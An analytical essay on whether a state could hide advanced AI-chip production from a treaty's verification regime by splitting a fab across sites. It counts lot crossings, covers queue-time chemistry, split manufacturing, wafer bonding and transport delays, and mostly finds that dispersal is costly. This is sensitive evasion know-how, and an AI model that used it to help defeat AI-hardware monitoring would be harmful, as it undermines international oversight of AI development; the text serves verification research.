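# Splitting Chip Production Across Several Sites to Avoid Detection

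## How a chip factory works and why it is hard to hide

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Advanced fabs use wafers 300 mm across, each of which carries many chips. Developers of advanced AI need thousands of processors to train and run large systems, and only a small number of fabs make them. These processors are therefore an obvious thing for an international agreement on AI to count, and every party would worry that another had an undeclared fab.

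One way to hide a fab might be to put the lithography in one building, the etching in another, the metal wiring in a third and the packaging in a fourth, so that no single building looks like a chip factory. How well that could work depends on the route a wafer takes through production and on what an observer can detect from outside an ordinary fab.

### One layer of one wafer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. The lowest layers form the transistors, and the upper layers form the wires that connect them. The factory builds the stack from the bottom up, making nearly every layer with the same short series of steps.

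First, a machine deposits a film, often only a few nanometres thick, over the whole wafer by letting gases react in a vacuum chamber. A coating machine then spins a light-sensitive liquid, the resist, across the film and bakes it. The lithography machine, or scanner, projects a pattern onto the resist patch by patch until it has covered the wafer. The pattern comes from a mask, a master plate for this one layer, and the scanner must align it with the layer underneath to within a few nanometres. A developer liquid then dissolves the resist that the light has changed, leaving openings. In the etcher, a plasma eats away the film through those openings while the remaining resist shields the rest. Other machines strip off the used resist and clean the wafer.

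Measuring tools check line widths, alignment and stray particles during production. Some of these checks come before the etch because a fab can still fix a misplaced pattern at that point by washing off the resist and exposing the layer again, which it can't do once the layer is etched.

Lithography determines how fine a chip's features can be. For the finest layers of the most advanced chips, fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. EUV light has such a short wavelength that air absorbs it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. Older deep-ultraviolet scanners can come closer to EUV's resolution if the fab exposes the same layer several times, but this adds steps.

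### Dozens of layers, the same machines

An advanced chip has dozens of mask layers, which are patterned layers that each need their own pass through lithography. No fab could afford a separate scanner and set of etchers for every layer, so instead of passing each station once, like a car on an assembly line, a wafer returns to the same kinds of machine for each layer. Engineers call this re-entrant flow, and it is the main reason why dividing a fab is harder than dividing most factories. Depending on how the steps are split between buildings, a wafer might have to travel between them dozens of times.

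Wafers go through production in groups called lots, usually of 25. Each lot travels in a sealed plastic carrier that keeps out the room's air and docks directly with each machine. In a modern fab, small vehicles on ceiling tracks take the carriers from machine to machine.

The reference plant is an illustrative fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month in lots of 25, with 60 mask layers and a cycle time of 75 days from entering production to leaving it. On average, it finishes one layer of a given wafer every day and a quarter. About 333 wafers enter each day and stay for 75 days, so at any moment the plant holds about 25,000 unfinished wafers, or 1,000 lots, known as its work in progress.

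Wafers spend much of the cycle time waiting, which can damage them because a freshly cleaned or etched surface reacts with oxygen and moisture. For many pairs of steps, engineers therefore set a queue-time limit, the longest a wafer may wait between the two steps before its surface degrades.

The first part of the route, which makes the transistors, is the front end of line. The metal wiring above them is the back end of line. The fab builds it on the same wafer with much the same loop, but with different films, and with metals such as copper that can ruin transistors if they spread into the front-end machines. (Some policy documents use "back end" for packaging and testing, which come later and are a different business.)

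After the last layer, technicians test the chips with fine electrical probes and a packaging plant saws the wafer apart. Packaging AI chips is itself demanding because the processor has to sit right beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which other specialised factories make. Advanced packaging joins the logic and memory chips into one unit.

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and it is usually low when a process is new. Engineers raise it by tracing defects to the steps and machines that caused them, which is called yield learning. To do this, they need to measure a large number of wafers and know where each one was processed.

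### What a whole fab shows from outside

In verification, a signature is anything observable from outside, such as power use, deliveries or waste, that points to a particular activity. A modern chip factory, or fab, has many signatures. A well-documented example is the complex that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading maker of advanced chips, is building north of Phoenix. TSMC applied for US federal money to equip it, so the government had to review the project in public.

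That review, the *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024), comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the subsidy programme. It describes a site of 1,129 acres, about 4.6 square kilometres, with three fabs and an investment of more than $65 billion. TSMC bought the land in December 2020 and began building the first fab in April 2021 and the second in February 2022. NIST's summary of the award lists over 6,000 permanent manufacturing jobs and over 20,000 construction jobs. The project has since grown to $165 billion, according to *Here’s how TSMC Arizona is committing to environmental stewardship*, from the regional business outlet AZ Big Media. The article also mentions solar panels that shade 4,000 parking spaces, and a satellite could see the size of the car park even if every machine were indoors.

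A large advanced fab draws on the order of 100 megawatts of electricity, day and night, to run its machines and the fans that circulate cleanroom air. Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. At Phoenix the waste heat leaves through cooling towers, and AZ Big Media notes that the vapour is visible on cold mornings. Many other industries also use cooling towers, so the towers show only that a building gives off a lot of heat.

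Fabs rinse wafers after many production steps with ultrapure water, which a treatment plant has stripped of almost all impurities. In Business Phoenix's *Arizona's Semiconductor Boom Sparks Environmental Concerns* puts the Phoenix site's expected use at more than 17 million gallons (about 64 million litres) a day, as much as 57,000 households. Recycling may make this signature weaker than that figure suggests. TSMC plans a reclamation system that can reuse 95 percent or more of its water, and a fab that recycles at that rate takes far less from the city main than it uses in total, though it needs a large treatment works on the site.

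Fabs also need gases in bulk. An encyclopedia article, *TSMC Arizona*, names Linde as the on-site supplier of nitrogen, oxygen and argon, and Air Liquide as the supplier of hydrogen, helium and carbon dioxide. Fabs use smaller amounts of specialty gases, some of them toxic and some, like silane, able to catch fire on contact with air. Production creates emissions and waste, so NIST also lists air emission controls, wastewater pre-treatment and bulk storage for hazardous materials. TSMC has committed to equipment that destroys at least 90 percent of the fluorinated greenhouse gases that its etchers and deposition chambers give off. It also separates waste containing certain long-lived fluorinated chemicals and sends it to a licensed plant elsewhere.

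The machines may be the strongest evidence of a chip factory, even though they are indoors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV scanners. The deposition, etching and measuring tools at Phoenix come from a few firms, including Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. These suppliers know who their customers are and often send their own engineers to install and maintain the machines.

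Nobody tried to hide the Phoenix site, and some details about it are public only because TSMC filed for permits, which a secret fab would not do. A secret fab could also be much smaller, so the power use of three commercial fabs is a poor guide to how much power a plant with the reference plant's modest output would need. But even a smaller fab would need clean air, pure water, dangerous gases, scrubbers and people who know how to run the plant.

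### Why an agreement on AI would watch the factories

Most proposals for limiting AI development start from chips, because they are physical and expensive, while software is easy to copy and hard to see. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) compared two ways of counting chips, tracking data centres and tracking the chips themselves from the factory onwards, and preferred the second.

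Scher and Thiergart's reason is that AI training could be split among smaller data centres. A training run that needs 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick for AI hardware, might in future use twenty sites with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide it. More recent figures also suggest that data centres can be hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a catalogue of large data centres that the research group Epoch AI compiled from public sources. The sites in it hold only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the chips to an owner.

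Production looks easier to monitor. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that make new cutting-edge AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest plan for using this bottleneck, in the form of a draft treaty. Article VI would require monitoring of each chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared data centre. The same rules would cover factories that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Any production that inspectors could not track would have to stop. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the consensus of an executive council led by the United States and China.

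Of the eight verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include some tracking of chip production, but only three include fab inspections.

### What researchers make of an undeclared fab

All this accounting covers only the factories that inspectors know about, so however thorough the inspections are, someone also has to look for undeclared fabs. Nuclear inspections show why, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes in detail. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first designed its checks around the nuclear sites that states declared, and it repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon despite the inspections. Baker found four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it did so mainly or entirely because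 intelligence agencies had tipped it off. In the fourth, Iraq, the agency had exceptional powers after the Gulf War.

Baker suggests three tools for dealing with undeclared fabs. States could look for secret construction using national technical means, such as satellites, monitor the sales of companies that supply fabs, and settle suspicions about a particular place with a challenge inspection, which the host has agreed in advance not to refuse. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge that governments could watch for new fab construction with existing technology. They think a worldwide halt to AI chip production is feasible because of the "cost, size, and fragility" of chipmaking.

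Inspectors inside a building can learn a good deal from its machines. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that an EUV scanner shows what kind of chips a site can make, and that the floor area or the number of lithography machines limits how many. These are sensible rules of thumb for a complete fab, but counting lithography machines would not reveal the capacity of a building full of etchers with no scanner.

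Published judgements are fairly confident that a state would struggle to keep a fab secret. Scher and Thiergart write that building a chip supply chain covertly "appears very difficult", and they suspect that regulation and whistleblowers might be enough to expose one. The draft treaty's notes describe the existing chain as "hard to clandestinely replicate", though Scher and colleagues add that China has an emerging domestic supply chain which already makes some notable AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten make the strongest claim, that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today because such plants are too complex and large to build in secret.

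Scher and Thiergart worry that other ways of making chips could become practical, especially if a state had highly capable AI to help develop them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect fabs to become easier to hide as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, because a smaller fab would then be enough. But they argue that a fab will still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplies, so hidden data centres will become a problem first.

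These are short judgements more than worked-out results. Scher and Thiergart's judgement is a note in a long table of mechanisms, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not calculate how small a useful fab could be. The judgements also rest on two different kinds of reason, that a fab is big and that its machines, materials and experts are scarce and come from a few known places. Dividing the fab is meant to address its size and would do little about the scarcity.

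### Dividing the fab

Verification researchers have mostly considered the dispersal of computing rather than of chip production. The twenty small clusters in Scher and Thiergart's argument are data centres, and Wasil and colleagues mention computing power spread over several smaller sites as a weakness of remote detection. The draft treaty forbids members from breaking up a group of AI chips to get under the size at which monitoring starts, which is the equivalent of 16 H100s. Article VI has no matching rule for fabs, and Scher and colleagues leave the definition of a chip production facility to a future annex, so it is unclear whether several connected buildings would count as one. Baker's list of ways to make chips in secret includes false production figures, hidden machines at a declared fab and an undeclared fab, but not a fab split across several sites. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss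 the size of a covert fab without asking whether it has to be in one place.

Perhaps nobody has bothered because the idea is so unattractive commercially. Companies keep the whole loop in one building to save time and protect yield. But Scher and Thiergart, writing about AI companies, warn against confusing what firms do to save money with what a state could do. They assume opponents who might spend billions of dollars on evasion. A government willing to spend that much could tolerate a slow and wasteful fab in exchange for secrecy.

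Splitting a fab would produce several plainer buildings, each with less power, less water and fewer kinds of machine than a complete fab. It would also create traffic between the sites. Each trip by a lot of wafers would need a vehicle, a clean carrier and a place at either end to load and unload it. It is unclear whether splitting a fab removes the evidence or only moves it from one conspicuous site to several smaller ones and the roads between them.

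## Where the process can be cut

Some ways of dividing a fab would move each wafer between sites once, and others would do so nearly two hundred times. The simplest way to compare them is to count crossings, where a crossing is one trip by one lot from one site to another.

### Counting the crossings

The reference plant starts 10,000 wafers a month in lots of 25, or 400 lots, so a cut that every lot crosses once produces 400 crossings a month. Shipping finished wafers to a separate packaging plant is one such cut, and chip companies already do it routinely, often across oceans. Making the transistors in one building and the metal wiring in another is a second. An owner who made both cuts would have 800 crossings a month.

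Re-entrant flow means the other cuts require many more crossings between sites. If all the lithography has its own site, every lot has to go there and back once for each mask layer. With 60 layers, that is 60 × 2 = 120 crossings per lot, or 400 × 120 = 48,000 a month for 400 lots. If etch and deposition also have separate buildings, each lot goes from deposition to lithography, then to etch, then back to deposition for every layer. That is 60 × 3 = 180 crossings per lot, or 72,000 a month.

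The 48,000 crossings in a 30-day month average 1,600 a day, or one every 54 seconds. Each crossing is one lot moving between sites, and one vehicle can carry many lots. If slower transport added weeks to the cycle time, more wafers would be in the system at any moment, but the number of crossings would stay the same because 400 lots would still start each month and each would still make 120 trips.

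| Cut | Crossings per lot | Per month, 60 layers | Per month, 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before packaging | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| Between transistors and wiring | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| Separate wafers made in parallel, then bonded | 1 to 3 | 400 to 1,200 | 400 to 1,200 |
| One lithography layer sent out and back | 2 | 800 | 800 |
| Only the EUV layers sent out and back (about 20) | 40 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
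| All lithography on its own site | 120, or 160 with 80 layers | 48,000 | 64,000 |
| Lithography, etch and deposition all apart | 180, or 240 with 80 layers | 72,000 | 96,000 |

The EUV row also counts two crossings for each layer sent out. In *Business model and capital allocation strategy*, ASML's chief financial officer, Dassen (2024), put the average for advanced logic chips at 19 to 21 EUV exposures in 2025. At 20 exposures, a separate EUV site would mean 40 crossings per lot. Dassen expected 25 to 30 exposures by 2030, which would raise the monthly total to between 20,000 and 24,000 crossings. The actual number would be somewhat lower, because ASML counts one exposure on its newest, higher-resolution machines as two.

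This ranking has a large gap in the middle. The cuts with only a few crossings all leave scanners, etchers and deposition chambers together in at least one building, and that combination makes the building a fab. Separating these tools takes tens of thousands of crossings a month. The EUV-only split is a compromise that moves the rarest machine elsewhere, but the main building keeps its older scanners and all the other equipment.

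The count of 180 is approximate. It assumes that cleaning, polishing and measurement share a site with one of the three main steps, and a separate polishing plant would add trips. But some layers need no etch, because the fab uses the resist only as a stencil for firing ions into the silicon.

### How many layers a current chip has

Sixty layers is a round number that fits a process about three generations behind 5 nm. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* assumes around 60 masks for TSMC's 16 nm process. (Names like "16 nm" label a generation of technology and no longer measure any part of the chip.) It estimates 90 to 95 masks at 7 nm and 75 to 80 at 5 nm. The number fell at 5 nm because one EUV exposure can replace several exposures with older tools. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 on a variant of its 5 nm process, so 5 nm is the most relevant generation for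 comparison with existing AI chips.

Other estimates are close. An analyst on the industry site SemiWiki believes the 7 nm process has 78 masks and the 5 nm process 70. TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC* gives 81 for 5 nm, though that may not be independent evidence. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* measured the bars on a graph that TSMC showed without absolute numbers, and found 1.35 times as many masks at 5 nm as at 16 nm, which gives 81 if the 16 nm process has 60.

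Mask makers have also reported the average number of masks per set in their own orders. Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey* lists 49 at 32 nm, 57 at 22 nm and 60 at 16 nm. A later round, also covered by Semiconductor Engineering, found 76 for processes from 7 nm up to just under 11 nm.

Published layer totals for 3 nm and 2 nm are harder to find. TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024) cites a Korean press report that Samsung's 3 nm process has 20 EUV layers and its 2 nm process has a number in the high twenties. The total can't be worked out from these counts, since each new EUV layer may replace several others. Eighty layers seems a fair working figure for a current process, and it raises every per-layer result by a third. Separate lithography then requires 160 crossings per lot, or 64,000 a month, and the three-way split requires 240 per lot,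 or 96,000 a month. The cuts that need only one crossing per lot stay at 400 a month.

An undeclared fab might have no EUV scanner. AnandTech puts a 5 nm process without EUV at more than 110 masks. With 110 masks, putting lithography at a separate site would take 220 crossings per lot, or 88,000 a month, and the three-way split would take 132,000 a month. So a builder who can't get EUV machines would need the most crossings to disperse production.

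### Steps that have to stay together

Queue-time limits make many of the gaps between steps too short for a journey to another site. The arithmetic so far has included these gaps as possible places to cut.

In *Managing Time Constraints between Process Steps in Wafer Fabs*, INFICON, which sells scheduling software to fabs, explains that if a lot misses its window, it has to go back to the first of the two steps. The repeat uses up time on the first machine, which delays the lots behind it and makes them more likely to miss their own windows. INFICON calls this a "vicious cycle", and fabs try to avoid it by holding a lot at the first step until the second machine is likely to be free. If the two machines were in different towns, the journey would use up part of the window, and a late truck could mean redoing the whole load.

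Companies rarely publish their actual limits, and the 24 hours in INFICON's article is only a worked example. But the chemistry is well documented, and it suggests that three groups of steps would each be hard for an owner to split across sites.

**Coating, exposing, baking and developing the resist.** In most modern resists, light releases a small amount of acid. When the fab bakes the wafer after exposure, each acid molecule sets off many reactions that change how easily the resist dissolves. This process, called chemical amplification, makes the resist very sensitive both to light and to anything that destroys the acid before the bake. Even ammonia in the air neutralises acid at the top of the resist, so a skin that should dissolve stays behind and the lines come out with overhanging tops. *Environmental Stability of 193 nm Single Layer Chemically Amplified Resists* (1999) describes how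 the width and shape of a line shift with the delay between exposure and baking. The problem was serious enough in the 1990s that chipmakers added several layers of protection against airborne bases such as ammonia, according to Semiconductor Digest's *The impact of airborne molecular bases on DUV photoresists*.

Some newer EUV resists, which contain metal oxides, have a similar weakness. Castellanos, De Schepper and colleagues (2024), in *EUV metal oxide resists*, held exposed wafers in different atmospheres for a fixed time and then measured the printed lines. Line width drifted mostly because of humidity and contaminants, which together broke extra chemical groups off the resist. Improved formulas kept the width stable even in damp, contaminated air. SemiWiki's *Unraveling Dose Reduction in Metal Oxide Resists via Post Exposure Bake Environment* describes how imec, a Belgian chip research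 centre, tried in 2026 to use this sensitivity by tuning the atmosphere after exposure so that the resist needs less light.

None of this work gives a limit in minutes, and the results with improved formulas suggest that a longer wait may be chemically possible. But there is little reason to separate coating, exposure and developing, because fabs connect the machine that coats, bakes and develops directly to the scanner, and the pair fits easily in one building. The practical places to cut are before coating and after developing. A lithography site would also need the tools to check and redo its own patterns. Otherwise, wafers with misplaced patterns would travel to the etch site and back before anyone could fix them.

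**Cleaning before a gate or contact film.** Bare silicon exposed to air forms an oxide layer about a nanometre thick. The insulating film in a transistor's gate is only a few nanometres thick, so the extra oxide changes how the transistor switches. Under a metal contact, it adds electrical resistance. Fabs therefore clean the surface just before depositing either film, but the wafer starts to oxidise again almost at once.

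The patent *Semiconductor wafer manufacturing methods employing cleaning delay period* describes a problem that arises when a wafer finishes cleaning while the previous wafer is still in the oxide chamber. Enough oxide can grow during the wait to make the intended thickness "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve, so the patent proposes building a delay into the cleaning step. A drive between two buildings would be a much bigger problem than this pause inside one production line.

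For some of these sequences, fabs use cluster tools, in which a robot arm passes the wafer from chamber to chamber inside a shared vacuum. *Capacity Planning for Cluster Tools in the Semiconductor Industry* (2016) notes that this is done to keep air away from the surface. These steps happen inside a single machine, so they can't be split between sites. Other sequences allow a wait between steps. Before growing new crystalline silicon, a fab may let wafers wait for up to a day and then bake off the contamination, but a dirtier surface needs a longer and hotter bake, and transistors can take only limited heat.

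**Polishing and capping copper.** The fab makes copper wires by plating metal into trenches, heating it, polishing away the excess and sealing the surface with a thin cap. Between polishing and capping, the copper is bare, and moisture and leftover chemicals corrode it because its oxide protects it poorly. The corrosion is worse where the copper touches the trench lining, because the two metals act like a small battery. Arim Woo, a student at Hanyang University in Korea, has tested a detergent-like additive that slows this reaction during cleaning.

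Waiting makes copper damage more likely at two points in the sequence. *Post Cu CMP cleaning process evaluation for 32nm and 22nm technology nodes* (Bunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) found that missing metal and dendrites (branching copper growths) depended partly on how long wafers waited between plating and heating, and between polishing and capping. A dendrite that reaches the next wire causes a short circuit. The insulation can also break down gradually under voltage, which is the subject of an IBM study, *Processing and moisture effects on TDDB for Cu/ULK BEOL structures*. This breakdown typically happens at the surface between the insulation and the cap, which a long wait before capping can weaken. A fab that controls this wait poorly could produce chips that pass their tests and then fail early in a data centre.

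Engineers don't always know in advance which steps are sensitive to delay. In *Process queue time control, reactive or proactive?* (2018), Jophlin-Gut, Sherwood and colleagues describe three queue-time problems that turned up in one part of their fab, after which they began to impose limits earlier. Their fab was on one site, with short waits. Dividing a fab across sites would lengthen many more of the waits between steps, and its engineers would probably discover more of these problems, each by losing wafers.

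Because of these limits, the deposition site in the three-way split would need cleaning machines beside its film chambers, and it would have to polish and cap its own copper. The etch site would also need to clean, because plasma leaves residues that corrode metal. So no site could do only etching or only deposition. The number of crossings between sites would stay the same, as long as each trip begins with the wafer in a stable state, such as under a finished film or a developed resist pattern.

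### Transistors at one foundry, wiring at another

Engineers have already tried cutting the process between the transistors and the wiring, to guard against an untrusted foundry rather than to hide a factory. A foundry makes chips to other firms' designs and normally sees the whole design. It could copy the design, make extra chips and sell them, or add a malicious circuit. In split manufacturing, an advanced foundry makes the transistors and perhaps the lowest wires, and a second, trusted plant adds the rest, so the first foundry never learns how everything connects.

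The US military wanted split manufacturing because its trusted domestic suppliers had fallen behind. *Revisiting Obfuscation Metrics for Trusted Fabrication of Designs* (Nigussie, 2023), a US Army laboratory report, says they were at least two generations behind the best commercial foundries, whose chips were a tenth of the size and five times as energy-efficient. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) traces the idea back to a white paper that Carnegie Mellon and Stanford sent to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, around 2006.

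The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, took up split manufacturing in 2011 with its Trusted Integrated Chips programme. IARPA's *TIC Proposers Day* (2011) gives the aim as leading performance with "near absolute security assurance". According to Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2013), offshore foundries would make the transistor layers and trusted foundries would make the wiring.

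The programme produced working chips, including 130 nm chips that combined work from IBM's and GlobalFoundries' separate production lines. In measurements reported in a 2014 paper, whose abstract SemiWiki reproduces, splitting 130 nm test chips after the first metal layer had a negligible effect on speed and area compared with making them entirely at one foundry. Another design was an FPGA, a chip whose logic users can rearrange after manufacture, with 1.3 million transistors. A later run at 28 nm divided the work between Samsung's plants in Austin, Texas, and in South Korea. Perez and Pagliarini summarise the published demonstrations as having a fault rate of about zero and a performance loss of about 5 percent.

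The cut can't go just anywhere in the wiring. Advanced fabs fill each wire and the vertical connection beneath it (the via) with metal in a single operation, so the same plant has to make both. The first plant must therefore stop at a completed metal layer. The second plant's vias then have to land on the first plant's wires. Perez and Pagliarini give the basic rule as

minimum wire width ≥ via width + 2 × margin,

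where the wire belongs to the first plant, the via belongs to the second, and the margin is the metal that must surround the via on each side. If the via were 100 nm wide and needed 20 nm on each side, the wire would have to be at least 140 nm wide. Current design rules are much more intricate, with separate conditions for line ends and corners. When the two plants use different processes, designers may also have to redraw standard parts that straddle the cut. Memory blocks typically use four or five metal layers, so a low cut goes straight through them.

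Split manufacturing never became common, partly because few foundries have compatible processes and also want to work together. If the processes differ too much, routing the wires takes extra space or becomes impossible. The security was also less complete than IARPA had hoped, because design software puts connected parts close together, so a foundry can guess many of the missing wires. Some researchers claim to recover nearly all of them, and others very few. A lower cut hides more connections, but the wires there are finer and harder to connect to. Researchers at NYU Abu Dhabi say this trade-off between cost and security has limited adoption.

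Yield is more disputed. *LLE* (2023), a conference paper, says that split manufacturing loses yield because the two halves are hard to align. This seems to conflict with the reported fault rate of about zero. The paper promotes a rival technique, which is a reason to stress the problem, but both statements could be true, because a careful run of small test chips may have almost no faults even if the same method would lose money in mass production.

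Of these obstacles, only alignment would remain for a state dividing its own fab. The state would own both sites and could give them the same design rules, and it would not care whether people at the first site could guess the rest of the design. So the commercial failure of split manufacturing is weak evidence of whether a government could do it. The Samsung run is the closest precedent, since one company owned both plants.

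### From 130 nm to current chips

Alignment was much easier at 130 nm. The lowest wires in that generation repeated about every 300 nm, so a second site could miss by tens of nanometres and still make a connection. On Intel's current 18A process, the tightest wires repeat every 32 nm, according to KitGuru, so a second site has to come within a few nanometres. Each scanner also distorts its image slightly differently. For the most critical layers, some fabs send a wafer back to the scanner that printed the layer below, so that the distortions match. A second site would have to measure the first site's distortions and correct for them. This is probably achievable, since large chipmakers match machines across fabs, but the old test chips don't demonstrate it.

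An owner could ease the problem by cutting the process higher up, where the wires are wider. Wafers would still move between sites only once. But the first site would make the finest wiring as well as the transistors, so it would still need nearly all the most demanding equipment.

The demonstrations also used small chips, and a fault rate of about zero on those is compatible with serious losses on AI processors. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, roughly 60,000 times as many as the FPGA. If the split added one fatal defect for every ten square centimetres of wafer, a test chip of a tenth of a square centimetre would be lost about 1 percent of the time, which a small trial could easily miss. An H100 covers about eight square centimetres, so the same defects would hit more than half of those chips. Fewer than that would be unusable, because designers include spare circuits.

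The 28 nm run is better evidence than the 130 nm ones, but it also predates the use of EUV lithography in production. The programme does show that a wafer can leave one plant with its transistors finished and be made into working chips at another. This supports the one-crossing cut, but it is almost no evidence for a fab with separate lithography, where a wafer would have to survive the same kind of trip more than a hundred times with its transistors and finest wires only partly built.

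### Bonded wafers and wiring on the back

Newer chip designs allow the process to be cut at points that did not exist when IARPA started its programme. One is bonding, in which a manufacturer makes two wafers separately, presses them together face to face and joins their metal contacts. The wafers can come from different sites because they are not joined until the end. If one site sends its wafers to the other for bonding, each bonded lot takes one crossing. If both sites send their wafers to a third, each lot takes two, and a stack of three wafers could take three.

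Flash memory is moving this way. In ASML's forecast for 2030, Dassen assumes that manufacturers will bond the array of memory cells to a separate wafer carrying the control circuits. Flash stores data rather than doing an AI processor's calculations, so this is evidence about the method more than about AI chips. Security researchers have applied the same idea to logic. *A Modern Approach to IP Protection and Trojan Prevention* (Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) extends split manufacturing to stacked chips and disguises the vertical connections between them.

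Dividing one circuit between two stacked chips adds overhead because signals have to travel up and down between them. Nigussie's report calls this overhead "untenable" if designers cut every connection, and proposes cutting about 41 percent of the connections along a typical signal path as a starting target for security. A state that only wanted to divide production could cut far fewer connections, for example by putting memory on one wafer and logic on the other.

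But bonding disperses a fab less than the low number of crossings between sites suggests. Each wafer still needs its own lithography, etch and deposition, so each site is a smaller fab with a complete loop rather than a building with one kind of machine. The sites may be simpler, particularly if one wafer holds only coarse circuits.

Bonding also has a time limit. Chip Scale Review (2023) reports a test of individual chips bonded to a wafer, in which a 36-hour wait between process steps cut the electrical yield to 80 percent, from 98 percent without the extra delay. Only three wafers had the long wait, so the exact figure may not mean much, but few other published results link a specific delay to a specific loss. According to the article, waits of one to two days are expected in volume production. An owner would do better to ship the parts before the final cleaning and prepare the surfaces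 at the bonding site.

Backside power delivery creates the other new cut. Conventional chips carry both signals and power in the wiring above the transistors. In the newer design, the fab finishes the transistors and the signal wiring, bonds the wafer face down to a blank carrier wafer, and grinds away most of the original silicon. It then builds the power wiring on the exposed back. Intel's *Foundry 18A Technology Brief* (2026) describes tiny vertical connections through the silicon in each of the chip's basic circuit blocks. KitGuru counts 11 to 16 metal layers on the front of an 18A chip and three on the back. TSMC also plans backside power for its A16 process in the second half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*.

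A wafer could naturally move between sites when work shifts from its front to its back. The carrier covers the delicate front by then, and the remaining layers are few and relatively coarse. Dividing transistors, front wiring, back wiring and packaging among four sites would require only three crossings per lot, or 1,200 a month at the reference plant. Alignment would again be the difficulty, because bonding and grinding stretch the wafer slightly, and the back connections have to meet structures that the first site printed beforehand.

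Backside power also reduces the number of layers a little. Semiconductor Engineering's *VLSI 2026* explains that the lowest signal wires don't need to be packed as tightly once the power wires are gone from the front. Intel reports up to 44 percent fewer masks, but only at two of the lowest wiring layers, so a fab with separate lithography would need only slightly fewer crossings. The back site would take over three coarse metal layers from a process with around eighty masks, and the transistor site would still need the scanners, etchers and deposition chambers.

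## What transport adds to production time

In a fab on one site, a ceiling track carries a lot to its next machine in a few minutes. If the next machine is in another town, the move takes hours, and each lot makes that move 120 times when lithography is at a separate site.

### The parts of one crossing

A crossing takes longer than the drive itself. A lot that has finished its steps at one site waits until enough other lots are ready to make up a load. Workers then pack the sealed carriers into protective cases and put them on a vehicle. At the next site, workers unload the cases, clean the outside of the carriers and check some of the wafers for particles and damage, because a dirty lot could contaminate the machines it enters. The lot then joins the queue for its next machine.

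Six hours is a reasonable working figure for sites about two hours apart. All the times in this breakdown are assumptions:

| Part of the crossing | Hours |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a full load | 1 |
| Packing and loading | 0.5 |
| Driving | 2 |
| Unloading and unpacking | 0.5 |
| Inspection | 1 |
| Extra wait in the queue at the other end | 1 |

The last row covers only the extra wait, since the reference plant's 75 days already include the ordinary queues in front of each machine.

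The wait for a full load depends on how many lots are moving. With separate lithography, about 33 lots an hour would leave for the lithography site, so a load of 40 would take 72 minutes to fill and the average lot would wait 36 minutes. With a single cut between the transistors and the wiring, only 13 lots a day would cross, so the same load would take three days to fill and the average lot would wait a day and a half. The owner could send smaller loads more often, but would have little need to because each lot would cross only once.

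### From hours to days

The simplest estimate of the new cycle time is

new cycle time = old cycle time + crossings per lot × hours per crossing.

At 6 hours per crossing, one cut adds a negligible 6 hours to the reference plant's 75-day cycle time. Separate lithography requires 120 crossings, which add 720 hours, or 30 days, and raise the cycle time to 105 days. The table shows the results for different crossing times. Two hours might be possible between neighbouring buildings, and 24 hours is optimistic for an international flight.

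| Cut | Crossings per lot | Days at 2 hours | Days at 6 hours | Days at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before packaging, or between transistors and wiring | 1 | 75.1 | 75.3 | 76 |
| One lithography layer sent out and back | 2 | 75.2 | 75.5 | 77 |
| Only the EUV layers (about 20) | 40 | 78 | 85 | 115 |
| All lithography on its own site | 120 | 85 | 105 | 195 |
| Lithography, etch and deposition all apart | 180 | 90 | 120 | 255 |

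When lithography is done at a separate site, each additional hour per crossing adds five days to cycle time. Distance therefore increases cycle time substantially for the cuts at the bottom of the table, but hardly at all for those at the top.

The reference plant takes a day and a quarter per mask layer, which fits the common industry rule of thumb of 1 to 1.5 days, though companies seldom publish their own figures. SK hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, explains in its share prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), that production takes several hundred steps and that finer circuits need more steps and a longer cycle time. At the reference plant's pace, a current process with 80 layers would take 100 days. Separate lithography would raise that to 140 days, because each layer gains two crossings, which together take half a day. The increase is 40 percent however many layers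 the chip has.

### More unfinished wafers

A longer cycle time doesn't by itself reduce output. Once the system is full, a fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month also finishes 10,000 a month, less any it loses on the way. The longer cycle time does delay the first wafers by 30 days and leave more unfinished wafers in the system.

Little's law gives the number. John Little, an American operations researcher, proved in 1961 that in any stable system

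work in progress = output rate × cycle time.

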